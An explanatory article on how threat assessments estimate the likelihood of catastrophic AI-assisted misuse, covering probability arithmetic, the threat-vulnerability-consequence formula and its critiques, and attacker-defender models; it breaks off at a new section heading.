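# Estimating the likelihood of catastrophic AI misuse in threat assessments

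## What a likelihood estimate in a threat assessment measures

A threat assessment is a structured account of who might attack, how, and what they might target. For AI, the gravest threats involve catastrophic misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause mass death or comparable damage. Some assessments only list possible attackers and methods. Others also estimate the likelihood of these threats, as a probability or yearly frequency of a stated event.

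Only attacks with a person behind them count as misuse. Estimates of misuse leave out damage that an AI system might do without a human attacker, which is a different problem with no population of would-be attackers to count.

### From a claim to a question

The statement "terrorists could use AI to build a weapon" is too vague to be of much use, because "could" covers everything from barely possible to expected next year, and the statement sets no date by which it could be proven wrong. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) replaces such statements with the question of how likely people are to use system X for malicious use Y. According to the paper, the answer depends on the attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model. A test in which a model completes a dangerous task therefore shows that the misuse is plausible, but not how likely it is.

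For biological attacks, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) narrows the question to one that a forecaster could answer. In the attack it considers, one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, spend at least a month trying to turn a virus into a weapon. The resulting epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimate is the chance of such an attack per year.

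Each of these choices changes the estimate. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons, falls outside the definition because more than five of its members worked on them. The man suspected of the 2001 letter attacks in the United States counts as a lone attacker, but those attacks do not count as an epidemic. Another analyst could agree with Righetti about what has happened and what is likely to happen, yet publish a different figure by defining the event differently.

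### Attempt, success and catastrophe

Even with the attackers and the period fixed, "the likelihood of an attack" can refer to several events. An attempt is a real effort to carry out an attack, whether or not it succeeds. A successful attack is an attempt in which the attackers do what they set out to do, such as releasing an agent or disabling a system. A catastrophe is a successful attack whose harm passes the analyst's cut-off. Since a catastrophe requires a success and a success requires an attempt, the probabilities multiply:

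P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(catastrophe | success)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the chance of an attempt this year is 5%, one attempt in five succeeds, and one success in five becomes a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.2%. Someone who quotes 5% and someone who quotes 0.2% may hold identical views. (The threat, vulnerability and consequence formula, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) adopts as a working model of risk, divides the problem along similar lines.)

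Past terrorism gives a rough idea of how many attempts fail at each step. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They obtained the weapon in 263 cases (45%), while individuals did so in 26% of theirs. He suspects that such databases overstate the success rate because successes are easier to observe than failures. Those who obtain a weapon may still fail to hurt anyone. In another database he uses, only about a quarter of the terrorist attacks in Europe caused any deaths.

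The later factors have to be conditional on the earlier ones, and analysts can easily get this wrong. If half of all plotters are skilled enough to pass both stages of a plot and the other half would fail both, each stage has a 50% pass rate on its own. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but half of the plotters succeed, because everyone who passes the first stage also passes the second. Righetti corrects for this by judgement. He raises his estimate of the chance that people who manage the laboratory work can also handle the practical side of an attack, because they are probably unusually able or persistent. If they got through the laboratory work mostly by luck, the correction should be close to zero.

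The number of attempts also depends on how much effort counts as an attempt. Righetti estimates that, of the people who put in at least one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. An analyst who counted only efforts of three months or more would find about a third as many attempts but a higher success rate, and the product of the two would be the same. But if the two factors used different definitions, such as a count of one-month attempts and a success rate measured on people who worked for three months, the product would overstate the risk about threefold.

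His own figures show how carefully a reader has to check which event a number describes. Righetti starts from the people who could carry out the attack, about 89,000 worldwide on his central estimate, and multiplies by the share who would try in a given year. The result, about 1% a year, appears in his tables as the "likelihood of attack". Only capable people enter the calculation, so this is the likelihood of a successful attack. Attempts by people who would fail are missing from it, and the frequency of attempts must be higher. He then gives a successful release about a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which brings the likelihood of a catastrophe to 0.15% a year. (He rounds the inputs, so 1% times 20% does not reproduce that figure exactly.)

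### Yearly frequency and probability

A frequency, unlike a probability, can exceed one, since a country might see an average of two attempts a year. Converting one to the other requires an assumption about how attempts are distributed over time.

If attempts occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, we can find the chance of at least one in t years by dividing the period into n equal slices, each so short that it holds at most one attempt. The chance of an attempt in each slice is λt/n, so the chance that all n slices pass without an attempt is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices shrink. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore 1 − e^(−λt).

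| Average attempts per year (λ) | At least one in 1 year | In 2 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 98% | nearly 100% |

When λ is small, the frequency nearly equals the one-year probability, so people swap them without noticing. Over longer periods, they differ more. At 0.05 attempts a year, the average over ten years is 0.5 attempts, but the chance of at least one is 39%, because some decades would have two or more.

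A probability p over t years can also be converted back to a yearly rate, using λ = −ln(1 − p)/t. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. That corresponds to about 0.14 attacks a year, or a 13% chance in any single year. Dividing 50% by five would give 10%, which is too low. The same arithmetic applies to the later events. If there are 0.05 attempts a year and each has a one in 25 chance of ending in catastrophe, catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.002 a year, as in the top row of the table.

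Attempts at AI misuse may not be independent of one another or occur at a steady average rate. A publicised attack may bring imitators, and a new model may, within weeks, change the number of people able to attack. If the analyst can estimate how the frequency changes, they can add up the yearly values and use the total in place of λt. For example, frequencies of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 attempts a year in three successive years add up to 0.35, which gives a 30% chance of at least one attempt in that period, compared with 14% if the frequency had stayed at 0.05.

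The UK government's *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the speed of such changes as the reason for assessing malicious risks over two years and all others over five. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defined likelihood, for an earlier edition, as the chance that the scenario occurs at least once in the period. So a terrorist attack with a 5% chance over two years and a flood with a 5% chance over five years get the same likelihood score, though the attack's implied yearly frequency is two and a half times the flood's.

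### Words, bands and numbers

A threat assessment can state a likelihood as a phrase such as "unlikely", a band such as 1–5%, or a single figure with or without a range. Phrases are the easiest to agree on, largely because people can accept the same phrase while meaning different things by it. The UK government labels a likelihood of 5–25% "High". Elliott Wilkes of a cyber security firm, commenting on the 2023 register in Professional Security, said that the government defined the same range as "highly unlikely". If he was right, the government has given one band two labels that most readers would take for opposites. Both labels are defensible, because an event with a 10% chance probably will not happen, but 10% is high for a pandemic.

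Scores on a scale of ten or a hundred can be mistaken for probabilities. The FAIR Institute's *How to think about likelihood probability and frequency* describes how NIST SP 800-30, a US government guide to assessing information-security risk, converts phrases like "highly likely" into such scores. An 80 on that scale is not an 80% chance, so multiplying it by a number of deaths gives a meaningless result.

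Probability bands give each score a defined meaning while showing that the estimate is imprecise. The UK government uses five: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for an earlier edition of the assessment says that scores for malicious risks come from the intelligence profession's verbal yardstick, with assessors weighing intent against capability. The percentage is therefore based on a judgement made in words. Catastrophic misuse is likely to fall in the lowest band, where a chance of one in six hundred gets the same score as one in a billion.

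A single figure such as 0.15% can look like a measurement even though it is an estimate. The usual remedy is a credible interval, a range that the estimator believes contains the true value with a stated probability. Righetti gives each input a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from those ranges 100,000 times and records the spread of results. His 90% interval around 0.15% a year runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of seventy. Over two years, that interval would overlap three of the five bands in the UK register, though the comparison is loose because his estimate is global and the register concerns harm to the UK. The interval reflects only the uncertainty he assigned to the inputs and doesn't account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

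Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) provides the theory behind such ranges. In it, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Kaplan and Garrick argue that one number cannot express risk, because multiplying probability by consequence can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance. They also distinguish a frequency, which an analyst could in principle count over many trials, from the analyst's uncertainty about that frequency, which they represent as a probability curve. Averaging over the curve gives a single probability for the next trial.

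The averaging can change the estimate. If λ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, its average is 0.05, but the chance of at least one attempt in ten years is 34%. A known value of 0.05 would give 39%.

### Events that have never happened

Righetti's 0.15% is a degree of belief, because no one has yet caused an epidemic by a deliberate attack of the kind he models, so there are no past cases to count. Aven (2010) likewise says that a probability in a risk analysis refers to a relative frequency when the situation can recur and is subjective when the situation is unique.

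Kaplan and Garrick use a lottery to define probability as a degree of belief. Suppose a blindfolded person draws one coupon from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence that person has in drawing a number no higher than 632. The same scale applies to a horse race or a reactor accident. Kaplan and Garrick argue that probability is meant for exactly those situations where an analyst has too little data, and they reject the complaint that it can't be used there.

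A likelihood estimate describes a state of knowledge, but some estimates are still better than others. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes as saying that two people with the same total information must assign the same probability. Anyone who gives an estimate should therefore explain the knowledge behind it. The fact that an event has not happened is part of the evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks a certain kind of attack is equally likely to have an average rate of 0.05 or 0.005 a year. The probability of 25 years without an attack is 29% at the higher rate and 88% at the lower. After 25 such years, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 25%. If AI has changed what attackers can do, years without attacks before that change are weaker evidence about the years after it.

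The rest of the evidence must come from elsewhere, such as a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened. Righetti builds his 20% for escalation into an epidemic from smaller judgements: a 40% chance that any known design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it out, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Multiplied, these give 16%. Breaking the estimate up like this lets a critic dispute one part and recalculate. But he also says that the estimate draws heavily on private conversations with experts, which an outside reader cannot check.

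### Absolute risk and added risk

An estimate can describe the whole risk of an attack, with or without AI, or only the risk that AI adds. Righetti calculates both for a hypothetical future system. The system enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise a virus, and helps them produce a satisfactory attack plan. Before any new safeguards, the yearly likelihood of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, so AI adds 0.85 percentage points. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, of which AI accounts for 12,000.

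All of these figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. "Seven times as likely" omits the small starting probability, and a reader told only of "a 1% chance" would not know that most of that risk is new. A decision about safeguards for one model depends mainly on the added risk, because those safeguards cannot remove danger that existed without the model, whereas a health ministry planning for epidemics cares about the total risk.

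An estimate of added risk also needs a stated point of comparison. If an attacker uses AI for something he would have managed anyway, the attack is AI-assisted, but AI has added nothing to the risk. For this reason, Goldstein and Sastry include improvement over other methods among the things to measure when asking how useful a system would be to a bad actor. A new model can add a good deal of risk compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with a world where similar models are already available.

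The increase can come from more attempts as well as better odds of success. In Righetti's scenario, the number of capable people grows about elevenfold, to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less willing to attack. He also doubles the willingness of those groups, reasoning that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Part of the added risk in his estimate therefore rests on a guess about motives, which no test of the model's abilities could confirm.

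His intervals for the two cases overlap, at 0.02–1.4% without the system and 0.15–13% with it. Much of the uncertainty, including the willingness of trained biologists and the chance that a release spreads, affects both estimates in the same direction. An estimator can therefore be fairly confident that the system increases the risk, even when the intervals overlap and the size of the risk is very uncertain.

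## The threat, vulnerability and consequence formula

US homeland security planners combine the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do in a single formula:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × loss

The formula is usually written as Risk = T × V × C, where the three factors are threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Henry Willis and three colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, defined each factor so that an analyst could put a number on it. Threat is the probability that someone attempts to attack a particular target in a particular way within a stated period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attempt causes damage. Consequence is the average damage from the attacks that cause any. If a stadium has a 2% chance of being attacked this year, one attack in four would cause deaths, and those attacks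 would kill 1,000 people on average, the risk is 0.02 × 0.25 × 1,000, or five deaths a year.

An average is more useful for budgeting than for assessing catastrophes because it hides how widely outcomes vary. An average of 1,000 deaths per success could mean 1,000 every time, or 100,000 in one success out of a hundred and almost none in the rest. The formula gives five deaths a year in both cases. Kaplan and Garrick objected to expressing risk as one number for this reason. The RAND researchers accepted that an average can misrepresent rare and extreme events but used it anyway, partly because estimates of the extremes depend heavily on assumptions. An assessment of catastrophic misuse is about those extremes, so it needs either a separate probability that a success becomes a catastrophe or a definition of success that includes the analyst's cut-off for a catastrophe.

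The RAND report responded to a dispute over how to divide counterterrorism funding. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shared $675 million among the 50 urban areas it considered most at risk from terrorism, reportedly using a formula that gave population a weight of nine, infrastructure six and threat three. Critics complained that the money was not allocated according to risk, but they disagreed about what risk meant. Some meant which cities terrorists preferred, some meant weak infrastructure, and others meant how many people lived near a chemical store. Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence took all three into account.

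The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the practice of multiplying these factors to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a flood, the threat is the yearly probability of a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails under it, and the consequence is the damage behind the levee. Engineers can estimate the threat from river records and the vulnerability from soil tests. The review rated DHS's models of natural hazards as close to the state of the art, but noted that even mature assessments are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten.

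### Where the attack probability comes from

Analysts have no records of terrorism comparable to the river records used to estimate flood risk. RAND counts a person or group as a threat only if they have both the intent and the capability to do damage. Analysts have to judge both from intelligence, past attacks and expert opinion. In RAND's view, these sources support only crude estimates, because a precise estimate would require knowing the plans of every terrorist group, including groups no one has heard of. Vulnerability is easier to estimate because engineers can study a building before anyone attacks it. Consequence is also easier to estimate because armed forces have long studied what weapons do to people and structures.

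The quality of a threat estimate also depends on who makes it. The National Research Council's committee found that DHS relied on whichever terrorism specialists other agencies could spare and had no settled procedure for consulting them. The committee wanted DHS to write down the assumptions about intent and capability behind each probability, record where experts disagreed, and check over time how accurate the assumptions had been.

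A more systematic approach is to start with a general rate of attacks and adjust it for how attractive each target is. Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, a method known by its initials as CAPRA, calculate the yearly rate as

λ = λ₀ × A(asset) × A(scenario) × A(profile)

Here λ₀ is the baseline rate for one type of attack. The three A terms are the relative attractiveness of the asset, the scenario (which part of the asset the attackers aim at) and the profile (how they would reach it). If the baseline is 0.05 attacks a year and the three terms are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the rate is 0.005 attacks a year. For natural hazards all three terms equal one, because natural hazards don't choose targets. Ayyub and colleagues suggest setting the terms by how useful each option would seem to the attacker. Critics can then see and change the guess about motives,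 but someone still has to supply the baseline rate.

DHS's Terrorism Risk Assessment and Measurement tool, TRAM, shows how elaborate such guesses can become. Experts scored each asset from one to five on features that might appeal to a terrorist, such as the likely casualties or the asset's symbolic importance. They also guessed how much weight terrorists would put on each feature. The tool added up the weighted scores and multiplied the total by a similar figure for deterrence. The National Research Council doubted that experts could reliably estimate so many quantities from so little experience, and objected that TRAM's developers presented the results to three significant figures. When committee members asked whether anyone had validated the tool, the contractors said that experts had seen no counterintuitive results, or that the developers had adjusted the tool when they had. Such adjustments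 tend to make the results match the experts' expectations, whether or not those expectations are right.

NIST SP 800-30, the information-security guide, also separates the attempt from its outcome. An analyst first rates the likelihood that an adversary will initiate a threat event, considering the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. The analyst then rates the likelihood that the event, once initiated, will have an adverse impact, which depends on the system's weaknesses and safeguards. A lookup table combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood. A company that attackers probe every day, almost always without effect, would rate very high for initiation and very low for impact. A rarely targeted system with poor defences would have the opposite ratings. The two could have similar overall ratings, although only the second would benefit much from more protection.

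### Leaving the attack probability out

Because threat is the hardest factor to estimate, analysts have found several ways to do without it. The most direct is to calculate conditional risk (V × C), the expected loss if the attack is made. Ayyub and colleagues recommend working from the most certain factor to the least, so the analyst estimates the loss first, then the vulnerability, and then the attack rate. A decision-maker can stop early if the estimates so far are enough to decide on, and a cautious one might act on the loss alone. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) uses a similar order in its seven-step process for identifying risk, where the probability of the threat is estimated in the fifth step.

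Conditional risk can be enough to decide whether to adopt a single safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would reduce the expected loss from an attack from $500 million to $100 million. It pays for itself if attacks occur more often than 2/400, or 0.005, times a year. Someone who is sure that the frequency is between 0.01 and 0.1 does not need a better estimate. But if it could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.01, the decision depends on how likely an attack is.

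Comparing threats is harder because it also requires the likelihood of each attack. An attack that would kill 10,000 people has a hundred times the conditional risk of one that would kill 100. But if the larger attack has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and the smaller has a 5% chance, the larger accounts for one expected death a year and the smaller for five. Ranking AI threats by severity alone can therefore put them in the wrong order. A 2024 audit of AI risk assessments criticized threat lists that gave no likelihoods.

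Another way to avoid a probability is to use scores. Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP) is a seven-step method for infrastructure owners. A document of the same name from CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, describes the method's result as a product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Early versions sorted vulnerability and consequence into numbered bins. White, Burkhart and colleagues report that the version in a later water-industry standard uses probability estimates instead.

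Multiplying likelihood and consequence scores can rank threats in the wrong order. If one threat scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, and another scores 3 and 2, the products are 5 and 6, so the second ranks higher. But if each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, the scores should be added instead. The totals are then 6 and 5, which makes the first threat ten times as serious.

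They can also suggest more precision than anyone has. In one DHS illustration, protective measures in a downtown area raised a regional index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the department's analysts described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The National Research Council's committee could not tell whether this meant 31% fewer expected deaths, a 31% smaller financial loss, or neither. It pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, their order could be reversed.

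The last method is to replace a factor with a constant. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which gave out over $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008, set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant because it lacked the staff and time to assess each one. For most of the grant programmes that used a risk formula, it weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%, and for some it cut threat's weight to 10%. Population dominated the consequence term, so the committee concluded that the formula was roughly a population count.

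Those weights also show that FEMA could not have been using a simple product, because a weight of 0.1 on threat would lower every applicant's result by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Weights can change the ranking in a sum, but a sum can assign a high risk to a city that no one would attack. *The Path Forward*, the closing chapter of the National Academies' review, says that reducing the weight on threat is not an acceptable way to deal with uncertainty about it, and that DHS should state the uncertainty openly.

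Leaving out a factor can be reasonable when the decision does not depend on it. RAND estimated how terrorism risk was divided among US cities, using an insurance industry model with three different outlooks on the threat. Each city's share of the risk changed little when the likelihood of attacks with weapons of mass destruction changed. RAND warned that this was partly a product of the model, but the result suggests that an analyst may be able to divide a budget without knowing how likely an attack is overall, though not to decide how large the budget should be.

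### When threat and vulnerability rise together

Multiplying the factors can give the wrong risk even when the average for each one is correct. Suppose a site is poorly guarded half the time, and attackers can see when. During those periods, there is a 20% chance of an attack, and an attack would have an 80% chance of success. The rest of the time, an attack would have a 20% chance of success, but no one tries. The average threat is 0.1 and the average vulnerability is 0.5, so multiplying them gives a 0.05 chance of a successful attack. The true chance is half of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by more than a third.

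The missing part is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together:

average of (T × V) = average T × average V + covariance of T and V

In this example the covariance is 0.03. If badly informed attackers struck only when the site was well guarded, the covariance would be −0.03 and the true value would be 0.02. Both cases have the same averages, so someone who had only the averages couldn't tell which case applied.

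This kind of error can also change which site should be protected first. Suppose a second site has a constant threat of 0.12 and a constant vulnerability of 0.5, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.06. The first site is at greater risk, with a chance of 0.08, but multiplying its averages gives 0.05 and ranks it second. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, lists the failure to adjust for correlation among the formula's main faults. He also objects that risks calculated with it cannot be added across targets, and that the numbers for the three factors are ambiguous and subjective. The RAND report had already acknowledged part of the problem with adding risks. It allowed the sum only if the risks were independent, and noted that a nuclear attack on a city would change the risk to everything else in the damaged area.

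Errors from correlation arise from how people use the formula, and they can correct them by making vulnerability conditional on an attack, as RAND's definition does. In the example, attacks occur only when the guard is poor, so vulnerability is 0.8, and 0.1 × 0.8 gives the correct 0.08. People get the wrong answer when they average vulnerability over all periods, including those when no one would attack. This happens easily when one team estimates the threat and another studies the site. The National Research Council's committee often could not work out how DHS meant to combine its separate analyses, which had different assumptions and purposes.

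AI can also raise threat and vulnerability together. If a new system doubles both the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success, successful attacks become four times as frequent. An analyst who tests only how much the system improves an attacker's chances would find a twofold increase. Righetti allows for this by doubling some groups' willingness to attack.

### When attackers respond to the defence

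A harder problem arises when attackers react to the defender's actions. Suppose there are two sites, and at each one an attack has a 50% chance of success and a successful attack would cause a loss of 100. The yearly probability of an attack is 0.10 at the first site and 0.02 at the second. The total risk is (0.10 × 0.5 × 100) + (0.02 × 0.5 × 100) = 6. The first site accounts for 5 of this, so the defender spends the whole budget there and cuts that site's vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.1.

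If the attackers stay where they are, the risk falls to 2. If everyone who would have attacked the first site moves to the second, the threat there rises to 0.12 and the risk is 6, the same as before the money was spent. In general, if a share s of them moves, the risk is 2 + 4s. Some might also give up, and if they all did, the risk would be 1. Even accurate estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence made before the change do not show which of these results to expect.

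Similarly, a safeguard on an AI model removes the risk from people who want to misuse the model but give up when it refuses them. It leaves most of the risk from those who switch to a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

Because of this distinction, the National Research Council committee concluded that T × V × C is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, although it called the three-part division a suitable framework for organising information about risk. It accepted that analysts can in principle estimate conditional probabilities that allow for correlation and then multiply them. But they cannot represent feedback so simply, because a choice that changes one factor also changes the others. A terrorist, unlike a storm, may well choose a target because it is vulnerable.

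The formula is related to probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that analysts developed to study accidents at nuclear reactors. The committee quotes Rasmussen, who had already warned in 1976 that the best-known reactor study made a basic assumption that failures were random, which could not hold for deliberate human action.

The National Academies committee recommended that DHS replace Risk = T × V × C with Risk = f(T, V, C), which means only that risk depends on the three factors in some way. The new formula removes the false claim that risk is their product but provides no method for calculating risk, so the committee also recommended research into game theory, Bayesian methods and exercises in which a team plays the attacker. It advised placing only low confidence in most of DHS's risk analyses until the department made major improvements.

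A 2008 National Research Council review had already judged the department's Biological Threat Risk Assessment more harshly. DHS had used this computer model since 2006 to compare bioterrorism risks every two years. The review said that no one should base decisions on the model until DHS had corrected its faults, and that in its existing form it should not be used to assess biological, chemical or radioactive threats. The 2010 committee found that DHS had done too little in response. The model still used estimated probabilities to represent intelligent attackers. It also required more expert judgements than the few specialists in the field could support, and it was so complicated that only its developers, at the Battelle Memorial Institute, could run it.

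The Department of Health and Human Services, which prepares the country for a biological attack, declined to rely on the results. It had received a written report but not the software or the main input data, so its staff couldn't change an assumption to see what difference it made. A DHS representative said that other users, including the Department of Defense, were satisfied. The committee did not accept this answer, because the health department's complaint was that it couldn't check the results. For anyone estimating the likelihood of AI-assisted bioterrorism, a simpler model that outsiders can run may be worth some loss of detail.

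### The dispute over probabilistic analysis

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended assigning probabilities to terrorists' actions. They called expected loss a useful first indicator. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, whether it concerns a terrorist, a storm or an engineered system. Their position follows naturally from the view that a probability is a degree of belief.

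Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the difference is fundamental, because attackers act on their own information and may also learn what the defender believes. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two because he expects strong defences, and the bottom two because he expects them to fail, so he chooses the third. The two attacks that the defender thought most likely then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead trusts the defender's judgement and picks whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, the forecast comes true, but so would one that ranked the attacks at random.

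Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, everyone initially believes that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%. The attacker can attempt only one and cares only about succeeding. Without any defence, either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or divide it, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker learns nothing more, the defender should spend the budget on B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack would work. The table gives the example's probabilities and the expected deaths calculated from them.

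| What the attacker can find out | Attempts A | Attempts B | Successful attack | Deaths if all defence is on B | Deaths if defence is divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, the attacker chooses B only if he finds that it will work, and otherwise tries A without knowing whether it will work. A defender who spent the whole budget on B would lose 36,000 more lives on average than one who divided it. In the third row, the attacker checks both and does not attack if neither would work, which is why the attempts add up to only 72%.

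Brown and Cox describe the third case as the one with the lowest risk to the defender. An attack is least likely to be attempted in that case, but every attempt succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can find out nothing decisive. Better information prevents some failed attacks, but those would have done no harm in this example. An AI system that gave attackers a more accurate idea of their chances could similarly reduce the number of attempts while increasing the number of successes.

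Past data can mislead a defender in a related way. In another of their invented examples, Brown and Cox give the record of two types of attack, some by elite members of a group and some by ordinary ones:

| | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

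B works better for both kinds of attacker, and A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite members have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would think that A succeeds four times as often as B and would strengthen the defences against A. If that pushed attackers towards B, the success rate within each group would roughly double. Estimating the success rate of AI-assisted attacks from past attacks runs into the same difficulty if AI changes which people attempt which attacks.

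Ezell and Collins replied in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. They also objected that nobody had shown that methods illustrated with toy examples would work at the scale of a real terrorism assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts can't account for something terrorists know and they don't, and that one counterexample, even a toy one, is enough to disprove a general claim.

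The reply is a good argument against the claim that terrorism and engineering call for the same kind of probability judgement, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that expected loss is a useful first indicator. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but a rough indicator can still be useful if it sometimes fails. Neither side measured how often the formula produces bad recommendations in practice.

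The two sides also argued about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgement* (2005) as evidence that expert probabilities for political events and conflicts tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military programme for forecasting crises, which demanded 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox replied with an evaluation of the programme, which found that a model could come close to that standard largely by predicting that each country would stay as it had been. Such a model misses the start of every conflict. Accuracy is a poor measure of forecasts of catastrophic misuse for the same reason, since a forecaster who always predicts "no attack" will be right almost every year.

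Brown and Cox's example suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. If the defender considers all three rows of the first table equally likely, the average toll is 194,000 deaths with all the defence on B and 136,000 with it divided, so an ordinary probability calculation leads to the right choice. The calculation works because it includes what the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox say that analysts can model this, but they reject asking an expert directly for the probability of each attack and treating the answer as fixed. When nothing supports particular weights for the rows, they would rather leave the rows unweighted, and they recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender chooses the option with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Here the worst case is 342,000 deaths with all the defence on B and 144,000 with it divided, so the choice is the same.

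Their objection probably matters less for some estimates of AI misuse than for others. The number of people worldwide who would attempt an attack in a given year depends on the decisions of many individuals, most of whom will never read a threat assessment. Attackers' choice of model, method or target is much more likely to depend on the defences they meet.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

Cox proposes replacing the threat estimate with a model of how the attacker decides. In a two-level attacker-defender model, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that gives the defender the best result after that response. If L(x, y) is the loss when the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the defender chooses the x that minimises the largest possible value of L(x, y).

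In the earlier example of two sites, the defender cut the first site's vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.1. Suppose the same budget could instead cut vulnerability at both sites from 0.5 to 0.3. The risk would then be 0.12 × 0.3 × 100, or 3.6, wherever the attackers went. Protecting only the first site gives a risk of 2 + 4s, where s is the share of its attackers who move to the second. This is lower than 3.6 only if fewer than 40% move. A defender who expects attackers to look for the weaker site should therefore divide the budget, even though the first site accounted for five-sixths of the risk in the original estimates.

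Military analysts have used such models on real networks. According to the National Research Council, students in one course at the US Naval Postgraduate School did more than 100 studies of power grids, water supplies, railways and other systems, using public data and ordinary office software. Some of these models add a third level, in which the operator responds to the damage, for example by rerouting traffic. This improves the estimate of the consequence, because losing one substation matters little if electricity can take another path.

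The models require an assumption about what attackers want, and their results can change a good deal with it. Suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of 100 at one site and 60 at another, both sites have a vulnerability of 0.5, and the budget can reduce the two vulnerabilities by a total of 0.4. Against an attacker who wants to do the most damage, the best defence cuts the first site's vulnerability to 0.225 and the second's to 0.375. An attack on either site then has an expected loss of 22.5, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

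Suppose the attacker cares only about the second site, perhaps because it is a famous monument. The defender would do best to spend everything there, which would cut the expected loss from an attack to 6. But if the defender assumes this and is wrong, the first site has no extra protection and an attack on it has an expected loss of 50. Planning for the most damaging choice limits the expected loss to 22.5 whatever the attacker wants, though the defender would do better by guessing the motive correctly.

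Attackers may also know less than the model assumes, or choose carelessly. Someone who picks a method because he has read about it, or a target because he hates it, may not change plans when the defences change. For such a person, a fixed estimate of threat could be more accurate than a model of perfect calculation. AI threat assessments can cover attackers from state agencies to people acting alone, so one assumption is unlikely to fit them all.

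The losses of 6, 22.5 and 50 are all conditional on an attack. This kind of model can show where an attacker would strike and how best to prepare, but in its basic form it assumes that someone has already decided to attack. To turn 22.5 into a yearly risk, the analyst must multiply it by the expected number of attempts a year, which has to be estimated from evidence about people.

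## Why auditors object to threat lists without likelihoods

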